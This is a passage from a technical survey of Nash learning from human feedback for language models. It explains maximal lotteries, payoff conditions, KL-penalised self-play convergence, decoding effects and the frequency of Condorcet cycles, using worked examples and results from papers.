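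If the top cycle has exactly three members, all of them appear in the lottery. With four or more, some may be missing. Liu and colleagues give this example, in which every majority is two to one:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | – | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | – | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 33% | 33% | – |

Response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1, so all four belong to the top cycle. But the only Nash solution gives responses 1, 2 and 3 a third of the time each and never gives response 4. Response 3 does exactly as well as response 4 against responses 1 and 2, and beats response 4 directly. Response 4 wins only 44% of the time against the lottery.

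The missing response can even be a popular first choice. Three equal groups with the following rankings produce the table above:

- 1 over 2 over 3 over 4
- 2 over 3 over 4 over 1
- 4 over 3 over 1 over 2

A third of these people rank response 4 first, and nobody ranks response 3 first. The lottery still gives response 3 a third of the time because it depends only on pairwise majorities, not on how many people rank each response first.

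### From voting theory to language models

Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to the French mathematician Germain Kreweras, who introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and to Peter Fishburn, who developed their theory in 1984. Several researchers later rediscovered the same solution under other names.

One rediscovery came from machine learning. In a *duelling bandit* problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one wins a noisy comparison. In the contextual version, each round comes with information that affects which options are good, much as a prompt affects which responses are good. Dudík and colleagues studied this version in 2015 and called its solution the *von Neumann winner*. Munos and colleagues applied the same principle to language models in 2023, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved in 2025 that the target of Nash learning is a maximal lottery.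 Alignment researchers can therefore use decades of results on the strengths and weaknesses of maximal lotteries as a voting rule.

The proof must account for people who are indifferent between two responses. Voting theorists define maximal lotteries by majority margins, which ignore indifferent voters. Nash learning uses preference probabilities, which don't add up to 1 when some people are indifferent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore add half of the indifferent share to each side. The payoff then equals one half plus half the margin, so the game has the same solutions as the one voting theorists use.

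Nash learning can favour the less popular response if the payoff ignores indifference. Suppose 30% of people prefer y to z, 10% prefer z to y, and 60% are indifferent. If the indifferent people are split equally between the two, y wins 60% to 40% and the solution always gives y. If the payoff counts only strict preferences, so that a response earns nothing against itself, the policy with the best worst-case payoff gives z 75% of the time.

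Developers usually ask annotators to choose one response even if they have no preference. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the recorded choices lead to the maximal lottery if indifferent annotators choose at random. Real annotators may instead favour whichever response they see first, so developers should randomise the order.

### Other payoffs

The payoff need not be the preference probability itself. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games in which a player receives Ψ(P(y over y′)) for some function Ψ. They ask which functions preserve the properties described above, for the policy that the first player adopts. Assuming no ties, the answers are:

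| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| The policy always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t > ½ |
| The policy also mixes if there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) for all t |
| The policy never leaves the top cycle | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for all t |

Each condition is both necessary and sufficient. For the last two rows, this assumes that Ψ is continuous at ½.

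Choosing the Condorcet winner requires only that a defeat has a lower payoff than a draw and that a victory has at least the same payoff as a draw. Larger victories do not need higher payoffs than smaller ones. Keeping the policy within the top cycle also requires the payoff for a victory to be exactly as far above that for a draw as the payoff for the corresponding defeat is below it, which puts both players in the same position.

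Some natural-looking payoffs fail these tests. The logarithm of the preference probability, for example, meets the condition in the first row but not the second. Suppose three responses form the classic cycle with equal groups, and a fourth loses to each of them by 51% to 49%. With the ordinary payoff, Nash learning gives each response in the cycle a third of the time. With the logarithm, it always gives the fourth response, because the logarithm penalises a 33% result more than it rewards a 67% result. A guaranteed narrow defeat therefore has a higher payoff than an even mixture of victories, defeats and draws.

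Squaring the preference probability has the opposite effect, because it rewards large victories more than it penalises large defeats. Squaring meets the condition for mixing, but the policy can include responses outside the top cycle. If we replace the fourth response with three that form their own cycle, each losing 51% to 49% to every member of the top cycle, there is an equilibrium in which the first player gives one of these three 23% of the time.

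The log-odds of the preference probability, log(P / (1 − P)), meet all the conditions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this payoff is the difference between two scores. The opponent's choice then does not affect which policy is best for the first player, who maximises the average score, as in RLHF without a penalty. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the log-odds game as a natural generalisation of RLHF to preferences that no set of scores can represent.

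A payoff that depends only on which response the majority prefers also keeps the policy mixed and within the top cycle, although it jumps at ½ and so falls outside the general theorem. In the running example, three suitable payoffs give these policies:

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference probability | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Log-odds | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| Majority winner only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

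These three properties alone do not determine the proportions, so 50%, 20% and 30% is not the only reasonable way to randomise among A, B and C. Social choice theory does, however, offer reasons to choose one payoff over another.

Shi and colleagues also apply their results to errors in the preference model, treating its estimates as a distorted version of the true preference probabilities. Nash learning still finds the Condorcet winner if the model predicts the right majority for every pair, whatever its size, and gives exactly ½ when it compares a response with itself. To guarantee that the policy stays within the top cycle, the estimates for y over y′ and y′ over y must also add up to 1.

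Several preference models in practical use, including the one that Munos and colleagues proposed, do not guarantee that the estimated probabilities of y beating y′ and of y′ beating y add up to 1. A network that reads two responses in sequence may give inconsistent estimates when their order changes. Developers could correct this by running the model in both orders and averaging the estimate for y with 1 minus the estimate for y′. The estimates would then add up to 1, but the model could still be wrong about which response most people prefer.

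### Matching a target distribution

Some researchers want a mixed policy whose probabilities match people's preferences. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, the model would give those responses 51% and 49% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this extends to any number of responses by making each one's probability proportional to e^(r(y)). But if there are no ties, the Bradley-Terry model always implies a Condorcet winner, so every payoff that satisfies the conditions above leads to a policy that always gives the same response.

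Could some other payoff produce the target? Shi and colleagues prove that none can under three conditions that they consider necessary for practical training:

- Two identical responses always earn the same fixed payoff, C.
- For different responses, the payoff is a smooth function f of the ratio between their target probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison between two responses reveals only this ratio.
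- Neither C nor f depends on the number of possible responses, n.

The theorem says that no such payoff makes the target the only solution for every possible target.

The proof starts from the fact that, if the target policy is the only solution, it must earn the same payoff against every response. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the target probabilities. Then the sum

Σ pᵢ · f(pᵢ/pⱼ) + C · pⱼ,

taken over all responses i other than j, must be the same for every j. This must remain true if we move a little probability between two other responses. Only functions of the form f(u) = k · log u + b + d/u satisfy that requirement. If we substitute this form into the sum, the parts that vary with j are

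−k · log pⱼ + (C − b + (n − 1) · d) · pⱼ.

These are equal for every pⱼ only if k = 0 and C = b − (n − 1) · d. Since C, b and d cannot depend on n, d must also be 0, which leaves C = b. Every pair of responses then earns the same payoff, so every policy is a solution and the target is not unique.

The algebra also shows that we can get around the theorem by letting the payoff depend on n, with b = 0, d = −1 and C = n − 1. With two responses and a target of 80% and 20%, a player then earns 1 for giving the same response as the opponent, −¼ for giving the popular response against the unpopular one, and −4 for the reverse. The target policy earns the required average of 0 against either response. But this game rewards players for matching each other rather than for giving the response that people prefer. Developers would also need to know the number of possible responses, which is enormous and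 usually unknown for a language model.

The theorem covers only games without a KL penalty or similar term. Xiao, Li and colleagues match the Bradley-Terry target by adding a different regularising term to RLHF, and Liu and colleagues suggest looking for a comparable change to Nash learning. Neither approach would settle what to do in the running example, because nobody yet knows how to define the target when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, as Shi and colleagues point out.

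## Training towards the lottery, and what experiments show

We can calculate the lottery for the running example with a few lines of algebra, but a language model has too many possible responses for this method. Developers instead train the model in small steps against an opponent, usually a version of the model itself, and add a KL penalty. The penalty moves the target away from 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. With some training methods, only the average of the models from successive steps reaches the target, while the latest model is nearly deterministic.

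### The equilibrium with a KL penalty

With the penalty, a player's payoff is the chance of winning, minus τ times the divergence of the player's own policy from the reference policy π₀, plus τ times the divergence of the opponent's policy. The player cannot change the last term. Against a fixed opponent π′, the player therefore faces the RLHF problem again, with the win rate P(y over π′) in place of the score. The best reply gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(P(y over π′)/τ). At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

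π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(P(y over π)/τ) / Z.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) derives this condition and identifies its solution as a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept economists introduced in 1995 for players who favour better options but don't always choose the best one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) treats the condition as the shared target of Nash learning algorithms.

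Because π appears on both sides, we have to find the solution numerically. With a uniform reference policy, the running example gives these probabilities for A, B and C:

| τ | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34%, 34%, 32% | 35%, 38%, 27% |
| 0.1 | 44%, 32%, 24% | 33%, 65%, 2% |
| 0.01 | 51%, 21%, 28% | 0.1%, 99.9%, almost 0% |
| approaching 0 | 50%, 20%, 30% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

As τ shrinks, RLHF approaches a single response and Nash learning approaches the lottery. At τ = 0.1 the Nash policy still differs noticeably from the lottery. It even gives B more often than C, while the lottery gives C more often. An opponent who ignored the penalty and always gave A would win 52.5% of the time against this Nash policy, and nearly 60% of the time against the RLHF policy at the same τ.

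An uneven reference policy pulls the equilibrium towards itself. If the model gave A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10% before preference training, it gives A 73% of the time after training at τ = 0.1, and A 53%, B 17% and C 30% after training at τ = 0.01.

The penalty also removes the lottery's abrupt jumps. Suppose the group that ranks A first grows from 49% to 51% of the population. Without the penalty, A's probability jumps to 100%. With the penalty at τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, it rises only from 57% to 60%.

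### The same τ means different things

Papers often write τ for the penalty in both RLHF and Nash learning, as *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) does. Its values are not comparable between the two methods, because RLHF divides a difference in scores by τ, while Nash learning divides a difference in win rates.

When only A and B are available and the reference policy is uniform, RLHF with τ = 0.1 gives A 99.8% of the time because the fitted scores differ by 0.62. Nash learning with the same τ gives A 82% of the time because the win rates of A and B against any common opponent differ by only 0.15. There is no cycle in this case, and both methods would always give A without a penalty. When opinion is split fairly evenly, a score difference is about four times the corresponding difference in win rates, so a Nash penalty of 0.025 concentrates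 the policy roughly as much as an RLHF penalty of 0.1.

The gap widens as opinion becomes more one-sided. Scores can differ by any amount, but win rates lie between 0 and 1, so Nash learning cannot multiply the ratio between two responses' probabilities by more than e^(1/τ), which is about 2.7 at τ = 1. If an experimenter trained one model with each method at the same τ and the Nash model gave more varied outputs, that would therefore be little evidence about cycles.

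### One self-play update

In *self-play*, the opponent is the current model. The simplest version raises the probability of each response according to how well it does against that model:

π_new(y) = π(y) · e^(η · P(y over π)) / Z,

where η, the step size, controls how far one update moves the policy. There is no KL penalty here yet.

In the running example with η = 10, the starting policy gives each response a third of the time. Against that policy, A wins 51.7% of the time, B 53.3% and C 45%. Multiplying each probability by its exponential factor and rescaling gives 37% A, 44% B and 19% C. This new policy is the opponent for the next update. It gives B more often and C less often, which favours A, so A's win rate rises to 54.7% while B's drops to 49.2%. The second update raises A's probability to 54% and cuts B's to 37%.

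A real model has too many possible responses to list, so training relies on samples. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for SPPO, a self-play method from 2024. The current model generates several responses to each prompt, five in the paper's experiments. A preference model compares these responses with one another, and each response's average result is used to estimate its win rate. Training then adjusts the network so that the logarithm of each response's probability changes by about η × (win rate − ½). A response therefore becomes more probable if it wins 60% of the time and less probable if it wins 40%.

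### Why self-play can circle the lottery

Continuing the calculation for the running example gives this sequence:

| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| 9 | 12% | 2% | 86% |
| 13 | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| 18 | 99% | 1% | almost 0% |

Once the model mostly gives A, C wins most comparisons and becomes the most common response. B then replaces C because it beats C, and A replaces B for the same reason. The cycle repeats, and the swings become wider.

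A short argument shows that this is no accident of the numbers. Write p for the lottery and measure the policy's distance from it by KL(p, π). One update changes this distance by

log Z − η · P(p over π).

The lottery wins half the time against any mixture of A, B and C, so the second term is η/2. Z is the average of e^(η · P(y over π)) over the policy's responses. Their average win rate is ½, because a policy wins half the time against itself. The average of an exponential is greater than the exponential of the average unless all the values are equal, so log Z is greater than η/2 unless all three responses have the same win rate, which happens only at the lottery. Every update therefore moves the policy further from the lottery, although smaller steps move it more slowly.

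The average of the policies is much harder to beat than the latest policy. Over the 19 policies from the start to update 18, the model gives A 47% of the time on average, B 29% and C 24%. No response wins more than 52% of the time against this average, whereas C wins 60% of the time against the latest policy. Zhou and colleagues show in a comparison of algorithms that the theoretical guarantees for SPPO and for SPO, another self-play method from 2024, apply only to the average.

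A developer could use the average by keeping every past model and choosing one at random for each request, but storing and running them all is impractical. Munos and colleagues tried a more practical substitute, Nash-EMA, which averages the models' parameters and uses the result as the opponent. Averaging parameters only approximates averaging outputs, so if one network outputs A and another outputs C, a network with the average of their parameters won't necessarily output each half the time.

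### Making the latest model converge

A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference at every update, which can stop the circling. In the running example with τ = 0.1 and η = 1, penalised self-play settles at 44% A, 32% B and 24% C within about 50 updates. With τ = 0.01 and η = 10, the pull is too weak for steps of that size, and the policy keeps circling. With τ = 0.01 and η = 1, it settles, but reducing the error a hundredfold takes more than 700 updates. A small τ puts the target close to the lottery but makes it harder to reach.

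Nash-MD, the method that Munos and colleagues introduced, changes the opponent as well. Instead of the current policy π, the opponent is a blend that gives each response a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) · π₀(y)^(ητ). The update starts from this blend and raises each response's probability according to its win rate against the blend:

log π_new(y) = (1 − ητ) log π(y) + ητ log π₀(y) + η · P(y over blend) + constant.

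After each update, the KL divergence between the regularised equilibrium and the current policy is provably at most 1 − ητ times its previous value, plus 2η². If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the divergence after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy, so there is no need to store earlier ones. It weakens quickly as τ falls, from 800/(T + 1) at τ = 0.1 to 80,000/(T + 1) at τ = 0.01. One advantage over a related method that plays against the current policy is that the bound does not depend on the reference policy's smallest probability, which is tiny for a language model.

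*Extragradient* methods make each update in two steps. The model first makes a trial update against its current policy, then returns to its starting point and makes the real update against the trial policy. This counters circling because the model responds to its opponent's predicted next policy rather than the current one. In the running example, with η = 10 and no penalty, ordinary self-play ended at 99% A after 18 updates. Extragradient updates of the same size, from the same start, bring every probability to within three percentage points of the lottery.

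Zhou and colleagues built EGPO on this idea. They prove that, with a penalty, the latest policy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update, and that random errors in the estimated win rates add a fixed amount to the final error without slowing progress. Because of the trial update, each real update needs two rounds of comparisons. *Mirror-prox*, an older method from optimisation theory, works in much the same way, and some variants avoid the second round by reusing the previous one.

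Most of these proofs treat the policy as a list of separate probabilities, but changing one parameter of a network changes many probabilities at once. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) analyse self-play for policies with shared parameters. They prove that the latest policy converges if the penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to its parameters, and warn that training may be unstable otherwise.

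Their remedy is a *proximal-point* method, which adds a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model, called the anchor. Self-play is stable in this more heavily penalised game and solves it. The solution then becomes the new anchor, and the process repeats. The second penalty does not change the final target, because it is zero once the model stops moving and matches its anchor. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a running average of the model's parameters as the anchor.

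All these guarantees assume that training can estimate the win rates well, which is itself difficult. INPO, a method from 2024, avoids estimating each response's win rate by training directly on pairs of responses that the current model generates. Its original proof that the latest policy converges assumes that the policy stays close to the reference throughout training, which Zhou and colleagues say nobody has verified. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/τ. With τ = 0.01, the paper's bound gives at least a 90% chance that the policy in this case is still far from equilibrium after 1.8 billion samples.

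A model only generates responses it already tends to give, so it may never produce a rare one that would beat them. Nan and colleagues propose deliberately sampling from opponents that expose poorly explored parts of the game. With a population like the one in the running example, if the reference policy almost never gives one of the three replies, the training samples would contain only the other two and so no cycle.

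### Solving the game when the user asks

A developer can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and compute a lottery for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes Best-of-Nash, in which the model generates N candidate responses and a preference model compares every pair. A linear program then finds the maximal lottery over the candidates, from which the system can draw its answer. With 64 candidates, this requires 2,016 comparisons for one prompt.

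The second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with self-play over the N candidates and returns the average of all the policies. The policies are easy to average here because each is a list of N probabilities.

Neither method penalises distance from the reference policy, so the policy affects the result only by determining the candidates. In the running example, a model that gives A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10% would produce many copies of A among 64 candidates. The lottery still gives the copies of A a combined probability of 50%, provided that B and C each appear at least once. C would be missing from about one in 850 sets of 64 candidates. Neither method can recover a response that the model almost never produces.

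### The colour experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether training produces the predicted mixture. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. With a fixed prompt, they asked the model to choose its favourite colour from red, blue and green by completing a sentence with one word.

A program generated 2,048 synthetic comparisons. For each one, it drew two colours at random, drew a person from an invented population, and recorded which colour that person preferred. One copy of Gemma learned a reward model from these data. A second copy trained against that reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. A third copy trained by self-play with SPO. In each SPO step, the model samples several answers, and each answer's reward is the average share of recorded choices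 that favour it over the other samples.

The three populations gave these results:

| Population | RLHF with PPO | Self-play with SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups forming a cycle | green, probability about 1 | about 33% each |
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | red, probability about 1 | blue, probability about 1 |
| The same five people, with green removed | blue, probability about 1 | blue, probability about 1 |

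In the cycle, green won under RLHF by chance, and the experimenters describe it as an arbitrary colour. The second population is the earlier five-person example, in which blue is the Condorcet winner and red has the highest Borda score. Removing green switched RLHF's answer from red to blue but did not change self-play's answer. The experiment set the KL penalty to zero in both methods, and all three RLHF results match the theory for that case.

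The self-play result for the cycle is weaker evidence than it looks. The lottery is uniform when the groups are equal, but a policy with no preference among the three colour words would also have produced each one a third of the time. Two features of the SPO training also favour a uniform answer. The experimenters increased a bonus for entropy, which rewards spreading probability evenly, and they made 10% of each training batch a uniform sample of the colour words. The bonus cannot be the whole explanation, because self-play still concentrated on blue when blue was the Condorcet winner.

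The published pseudocode for SPO also returns a uniform mixture of every policy from training. As the simulation above shows, this mixture can be balanced even when the latest policy is nearly deterministic, so it would help to report the latest policy separately. A population like the one in the running example would also be a better test, because an entropy bonus alone could not produce a split of 50%, 20% and 30%.

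The two arms also differed in training length (30 epochs for SPO and four for PPO), batch size and learning rate. SPO used preference shares taken directly from the data, without a learned preference model that might get a majority wrong. The experiment therefore shows that self-play can produce the mixture when its estimates of people's preferences are nearly perfect and there are only three one-word answers.

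### Win rates and diversity on real preference data

Most experiments with real text measure only how often one model beats another. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger language model, PaLM 2, choose between their summaries. Against the RLHF model, the best Nash-MD model won 59.8% of the time, plain self-play won 48.9%, and the two Nash-EMA models that used averaged parameters won 47.7% and 51.0%. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because the quality of the learned reward and preference models also affects the result. They did not report how varied the summaries were.

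Zhou and colleagues likewise evaluated EGPO by win rates, as did Hosseini and colleagues with their own method. Its average win rate against reference answers rose from 62.9% to 73.5% on a summarisation task, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Best-of-Nash computes a probability for each candidate, so it would have been easy to count the candidates with nonzero probability on each prompt. That count would have indicated how often its preference model produces a cycle.

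Win rates cannot show whether a model is mixing. In the running example, the lottery would tie in a tournament against a model that always gives the same one of the three responses.

Tang and colleagues did measure diversity. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct by self-play on UltraFeedback prompts, using a small preference model called PairRM to choose between responses. They then generated 16 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. They scored the variety of these responses with Self-BLEU, which measures how much each response's wording overlaps with the others', so a lower score means more variety. The win rates below are adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

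| Penalty | Self-BLEU after round 1 | After round 3 | Win rate after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.751 | 0.758 | 28.5% |
| KL penalty | 0.747 | 0.691 | 34.2% |
| KL penalty in both directions | 0.747 | 0.714 | 35.4% |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.745 | 0.739 | 30.0% |

Unlike the usual KL penalty, the two-directional version also discourages dropping responses that the reference policy often gives. The chi-squared penalty measures distance from the reference in another way. Every penalty produced more varied responses and a higher win rate than unpenalised self-play. At least by these measures, developers can get more variety without accepting worse answers.

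But these results provide little evidence about lotteries. Unpenalised self-play, the version that aims at the lottery, produced the least varied responses. Tang and colleagues attribute the extra variety under the KL penalty to the reference policy, which already spreads its probability over several kinds of response. This variety is not the mixing that a majority cycle requires. The paper also gives a synthetic example with several equally good responses, where unpenalised self-play collapses onto one of them, but with a reward for entropy it keeps producing several. When the best responses tie, any mixture of them solves the game, so the objective does not prevent self-play from choosing just one.

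Self-BLEU also measures wording rather than substance. Sixteen differently worded versions of response B in the career example would score as diverse, although they all set out the same arguments on both sides. The comparison includes neither the model before self-play nor an RLHF model trained on the same data, so it does not show whether Nash learning preserves more variety than RLHF. To settle that, researchers could choose prompts with a known majority cycle, sample many responses from each trained model, sort them by the view they express, and compare the share of each view with the lottery.

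### How decoding can undo the mixture

Even if a model is trained perfectly, users get the mixture only if the system samples from it. *Greedy decoding*, the limit of very low temperature, always takes the most probable next token. Suppose a model has learned the lottery exactly and its first token settles which reply it will give. Greedy decoding then always gives A, which loses to C 60% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 raises A's share from 50% to 66%, and 0.2 raises it to 92%. In the colour experiment, where the whole answer is one word, greedy decoding would make the evenly mixed model always name the same colour, as the RLHF model does.

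Greedy decoding does not always pick the most common reply, because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose the model can begin reply A with any of five words, each with a probability of 10%, while B always begins with one word (20%) and C with another (30%). The model gives A half the time when it samples normally. Greedy decoding compares only the individual words, so it always gives C, even though 75% of people prefer B to C. At a temperature of 0.5, A's share falls to 28% and C's rises to 50%.

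The shares that users see can therefore depend on how many ways there are to begin each reply, which is unrelated to anyone's preferences. A temperature of 1 avoids this distortion, but many applications use lower temperatures to reduce errors. Best-of-Nash is less affected because it draws from its lottery after the model has written complete responses. The temperature still affects which candidates it can choose from, and with greedy decoding all 64 would normally be identical.

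## How often there is no Condorcet winner

If no two responses tie, the target of Nash learning is a mixture only when there is no Condorcet winner, so its practical importance depends on how often that happens. A Condorcet winner is unlikely when a few people rank a very large number of responses at random, but nearly every large election with a handful of candidates has one. Nobody appears to have measured how often human judgements of language models' responses produce one, so any estimate has to rest on theory and on evidence from other kinds of choice.

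### Small panels and many responses

Liu and colleagues study a panel of m annotators who each rank the same n responses to a prompt, independently and without ties. In the simplest version, every possible ranking is equally likely, which social choice theorists call *impartial culture*. If m is at least 3, the chance of a majority cycle somewhere among the responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This chance therefore approaches 100% exponentially fast as n grows.

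Three annotators who rank three responses at random produce a cycle one time in 18. If we divide n responses into separate groups of three, the rankings within each group are independent of those in the others, so the chance that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). This chance falls exponentially as n grows, and is 15% for 99 responses and 0.3% for 300.

A Condorcet winner can exist alongside a cycle, and its chance falls more slowly, in proportion to

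n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three annotators, the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so halving the chance takes four times as many responses. With five, it is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3, and halving the chance takes about 2.8 times as many.

To see why, let ℓ = ⌈m/2⌉. A rival stops a response from being the Condorcet winner if at least ℓ annotators prefer the rival. If the response is in the top fraction x of every annotator's ranking, the chance that ℓ particular annotators all prefer a given rival is at most about x^ℓ. With n rivals, the response is likely to be the Condorcet winner only if x^ℓ is no more than about 1/n, so it must be in roughly the top fraction n^(−1/ℓ) of each of the m rankings. The chance of that is about n^(−m/ℓ). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so multiplying by n gives the formula.

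Mark Garman and Morton Kamien conjectured in 1968 that, under impartial culture, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks to zero as the number of options grows. Robert May proved this in 1971 and found how fast the chance shrinks with three voters. The exact rate for more voters was unknown until Sauermann's *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) gave it for every fixed odd number of voters. With three voters and a large number of options n, the chance is about 2.78/√n, which is 28% for 100 options, 9% for 1,000 and 3% for 10,000.

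When a small panel has no Condorcet winner, the top cycle is usually very large. Berchenko and Liu (2026) prove in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* that, for a fixed odd panel, the chance that the top cycle contains every response approaches 100% as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the chance that it contains exactly three responses falls as n^(−3/2), much faster than the chance of a Condorcet winner. The lottery can leave out many members of a large top cycle, so these results do not show how many responses a Nash-trained model would give.

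### Why the order of limits matters

Under impartial culture, no response is better liked than any other. Liu and colleagues relax this assumption with the *Luce model*, in which each response has a positive weight. An annotator builds a ranking from the top down, and at each step the chance of choosing a response is its weight divided by the total weight of the remaining responses. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, the chance of a cycle still approaches 100% exponentially, and the chance of a Condorcet winner still falls at the rate given above. With five annotators, a Condorcet winner still becomes unlikely even if one of them does not follow the Luce model.

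Liu and colleagues find it surprising that this remains true when one response has a much larger weight than the rest. But the theorem is about majorities within a small panel, which can differ from majorities in the population the panel comes from.

In the Luce model, the population has no cycle at all. Liu and colleagues show that an annotator's ranking is equivalent to a race in which each response has an independent random finishing time, and responses with larger weights tend to finish sooner. Response i finishes before response j with probability

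λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

If we set each response's score to the logarithm of its weight, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Scores can therefore represent the population's preferences perfectly, and if the weights are distinct, the response with the largest weight is the population's Condorcet winner. For a fixed set of responses, the law of large numbers implies that as the panel grows, the chance that its majorities match the population's approaches 100%, and so does the chance that it has a Condorcet winner.

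Suppose there are 1,000 responses, a favourite with a weight of 2 and the rest with a weight of 1, so that two thirds of the population prefer the favourite to any given alternative. The favourite is the panel's Condorcet winner less than 0.1% of the time with three annotators and more than 99.9% of the time with 201. With 201 annotators, there would have to be at least 800,000 responses before the favourite became more likely than not to lose to at least one of them.

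How often there is no Condorcet winner depends on whether the number of responses or the number of annotators grows. When the panel stays small, each added response is another chance for a couple of annotators to share an unusual preference. Unusual preferences average out if the panel grows while the set of responses stays the same. Under the Luce model with distinct weights, the population agrees by majority on a best response, so cycles are an artefact of small panels. A lottery based on such a cycle would reflect which annotators happened to be on the panel.

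Liu and colleagues justify their choice of limit by arguing that developers have finitely many annotators while a language model can generate unlimited responses. This is true if each exact text counts as a separate response, but most of those texts are rewordings of a few replies. The Luce model treats each rewording as an independent option, whereas a real annotator would rank near-identical texts close together. Sauermann makes a similar point about friends choosing a holiday rental. Some options resemble each other and some are better than others, so in practice a Condorcet winner should be much more likely than impartial culture implies.

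The Luce theorem also gives little guidance about realistic numbers of responses. Even with three annotators and equal weights, Liu and colleagues' explicit upper bound on the chance of a Condorcet winner falls below 100% only when there are more than 10^30 responses. Their simulations, though, follow the predicted rate with far fewer responses.

Equal weights are a special case because the population is evenly split over every pair of responses, so enlarging the panel does not reveal a favourite. With three responses, the chance of a cycle approaches 8.8% as the panel grows. Pittel (2025) proves in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* that if the number of responses, n, also grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks to zero, even when the panel grows much faster than n⁴.

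*Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) analyses the Mallows model, in which voters' rankings scatter around a shared reference ranking. For a fixed set of options, even a slight tendency towards the reference ranking is enough for the probability that its top option is the Condorcet winner to approach 100% as the electorate grows. With three options, the probability that the bottom one is the Condorcet winner instead falls exponentially.

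### Cycles that a larger panel does not remove

The Luce and Mallows models both describe people who vary around a common tendency. In the running example, by contrast, three groups hold distinct opinions, and the cycle belongs to the population itself. A larger panel then makes it more likely that the cycle will appear in the data. The chance of a cycle among three responses is:

| Population | 3 annotators | 101 annotators | Limit |
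|---|---|---|---|
| Every ranking equally likely | 5.6% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Luce model with weights 4, 2 and 1 | 2.5% | under 0.03% | 0% |
| Running example (40%, 35%, 25%) | 21% | 98% | 100% |

Sauermann proves that a Condorcet winner is least likely under an extension of the classic cycle to any number of options. Many researchers had assumed that the worst case was impartial culture. In the extended cycle, each voter starts at a random point on the same circle of options and ranks them in order around it. With three voters and 100 options, the chance of a Condorcet winner is then 3%, about a ninth of its value under impartial culture.

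Distinct groups do not always produce a cycle. For three responses, Liu and colleagues divided the population at random among the six possible rankings, treating every division as equally likely. About 6% of these divisions produced a cycle (the exact probability is 1 in 16). Surveying more people would not reduce this figure, because the simulation draws the shares of the whole population rather than of a sample. But real opinions may not resemble a random division, so 6% is a benchmark rather than an estimate for language models.

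Some kinds of disagreement rule out cycles. Suppose the responses can be arranged along a single line so that each person likes responses less the further they lie from that person's favourite in either direction. If the number of people is odd, the median person's favourite is the Condorcet winner. The three career replies could be arranged from most to least committal as A, B, C. The first two groups fit this pattern, but the third, which likes C best, ranks A above B because A is briefer. If that group ranked B second, B would beat A with 60% and C with 75%, and there would be no cycle. The example therefore depends on people caring about brevity as well as commitment. Responses to real prompts differ in many ways at once, including tone, length, caution and accuracy, so cycles are possible but not necessarily common.

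### Elections, polls and surveys

Cycles are rare in political elections. *BallotRank* (2026) found no Condorcet winner in 2 of 538 elections in the United States and 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found none in 13 of 1,171 elections, some of which may also be in the *BallotRank* data.

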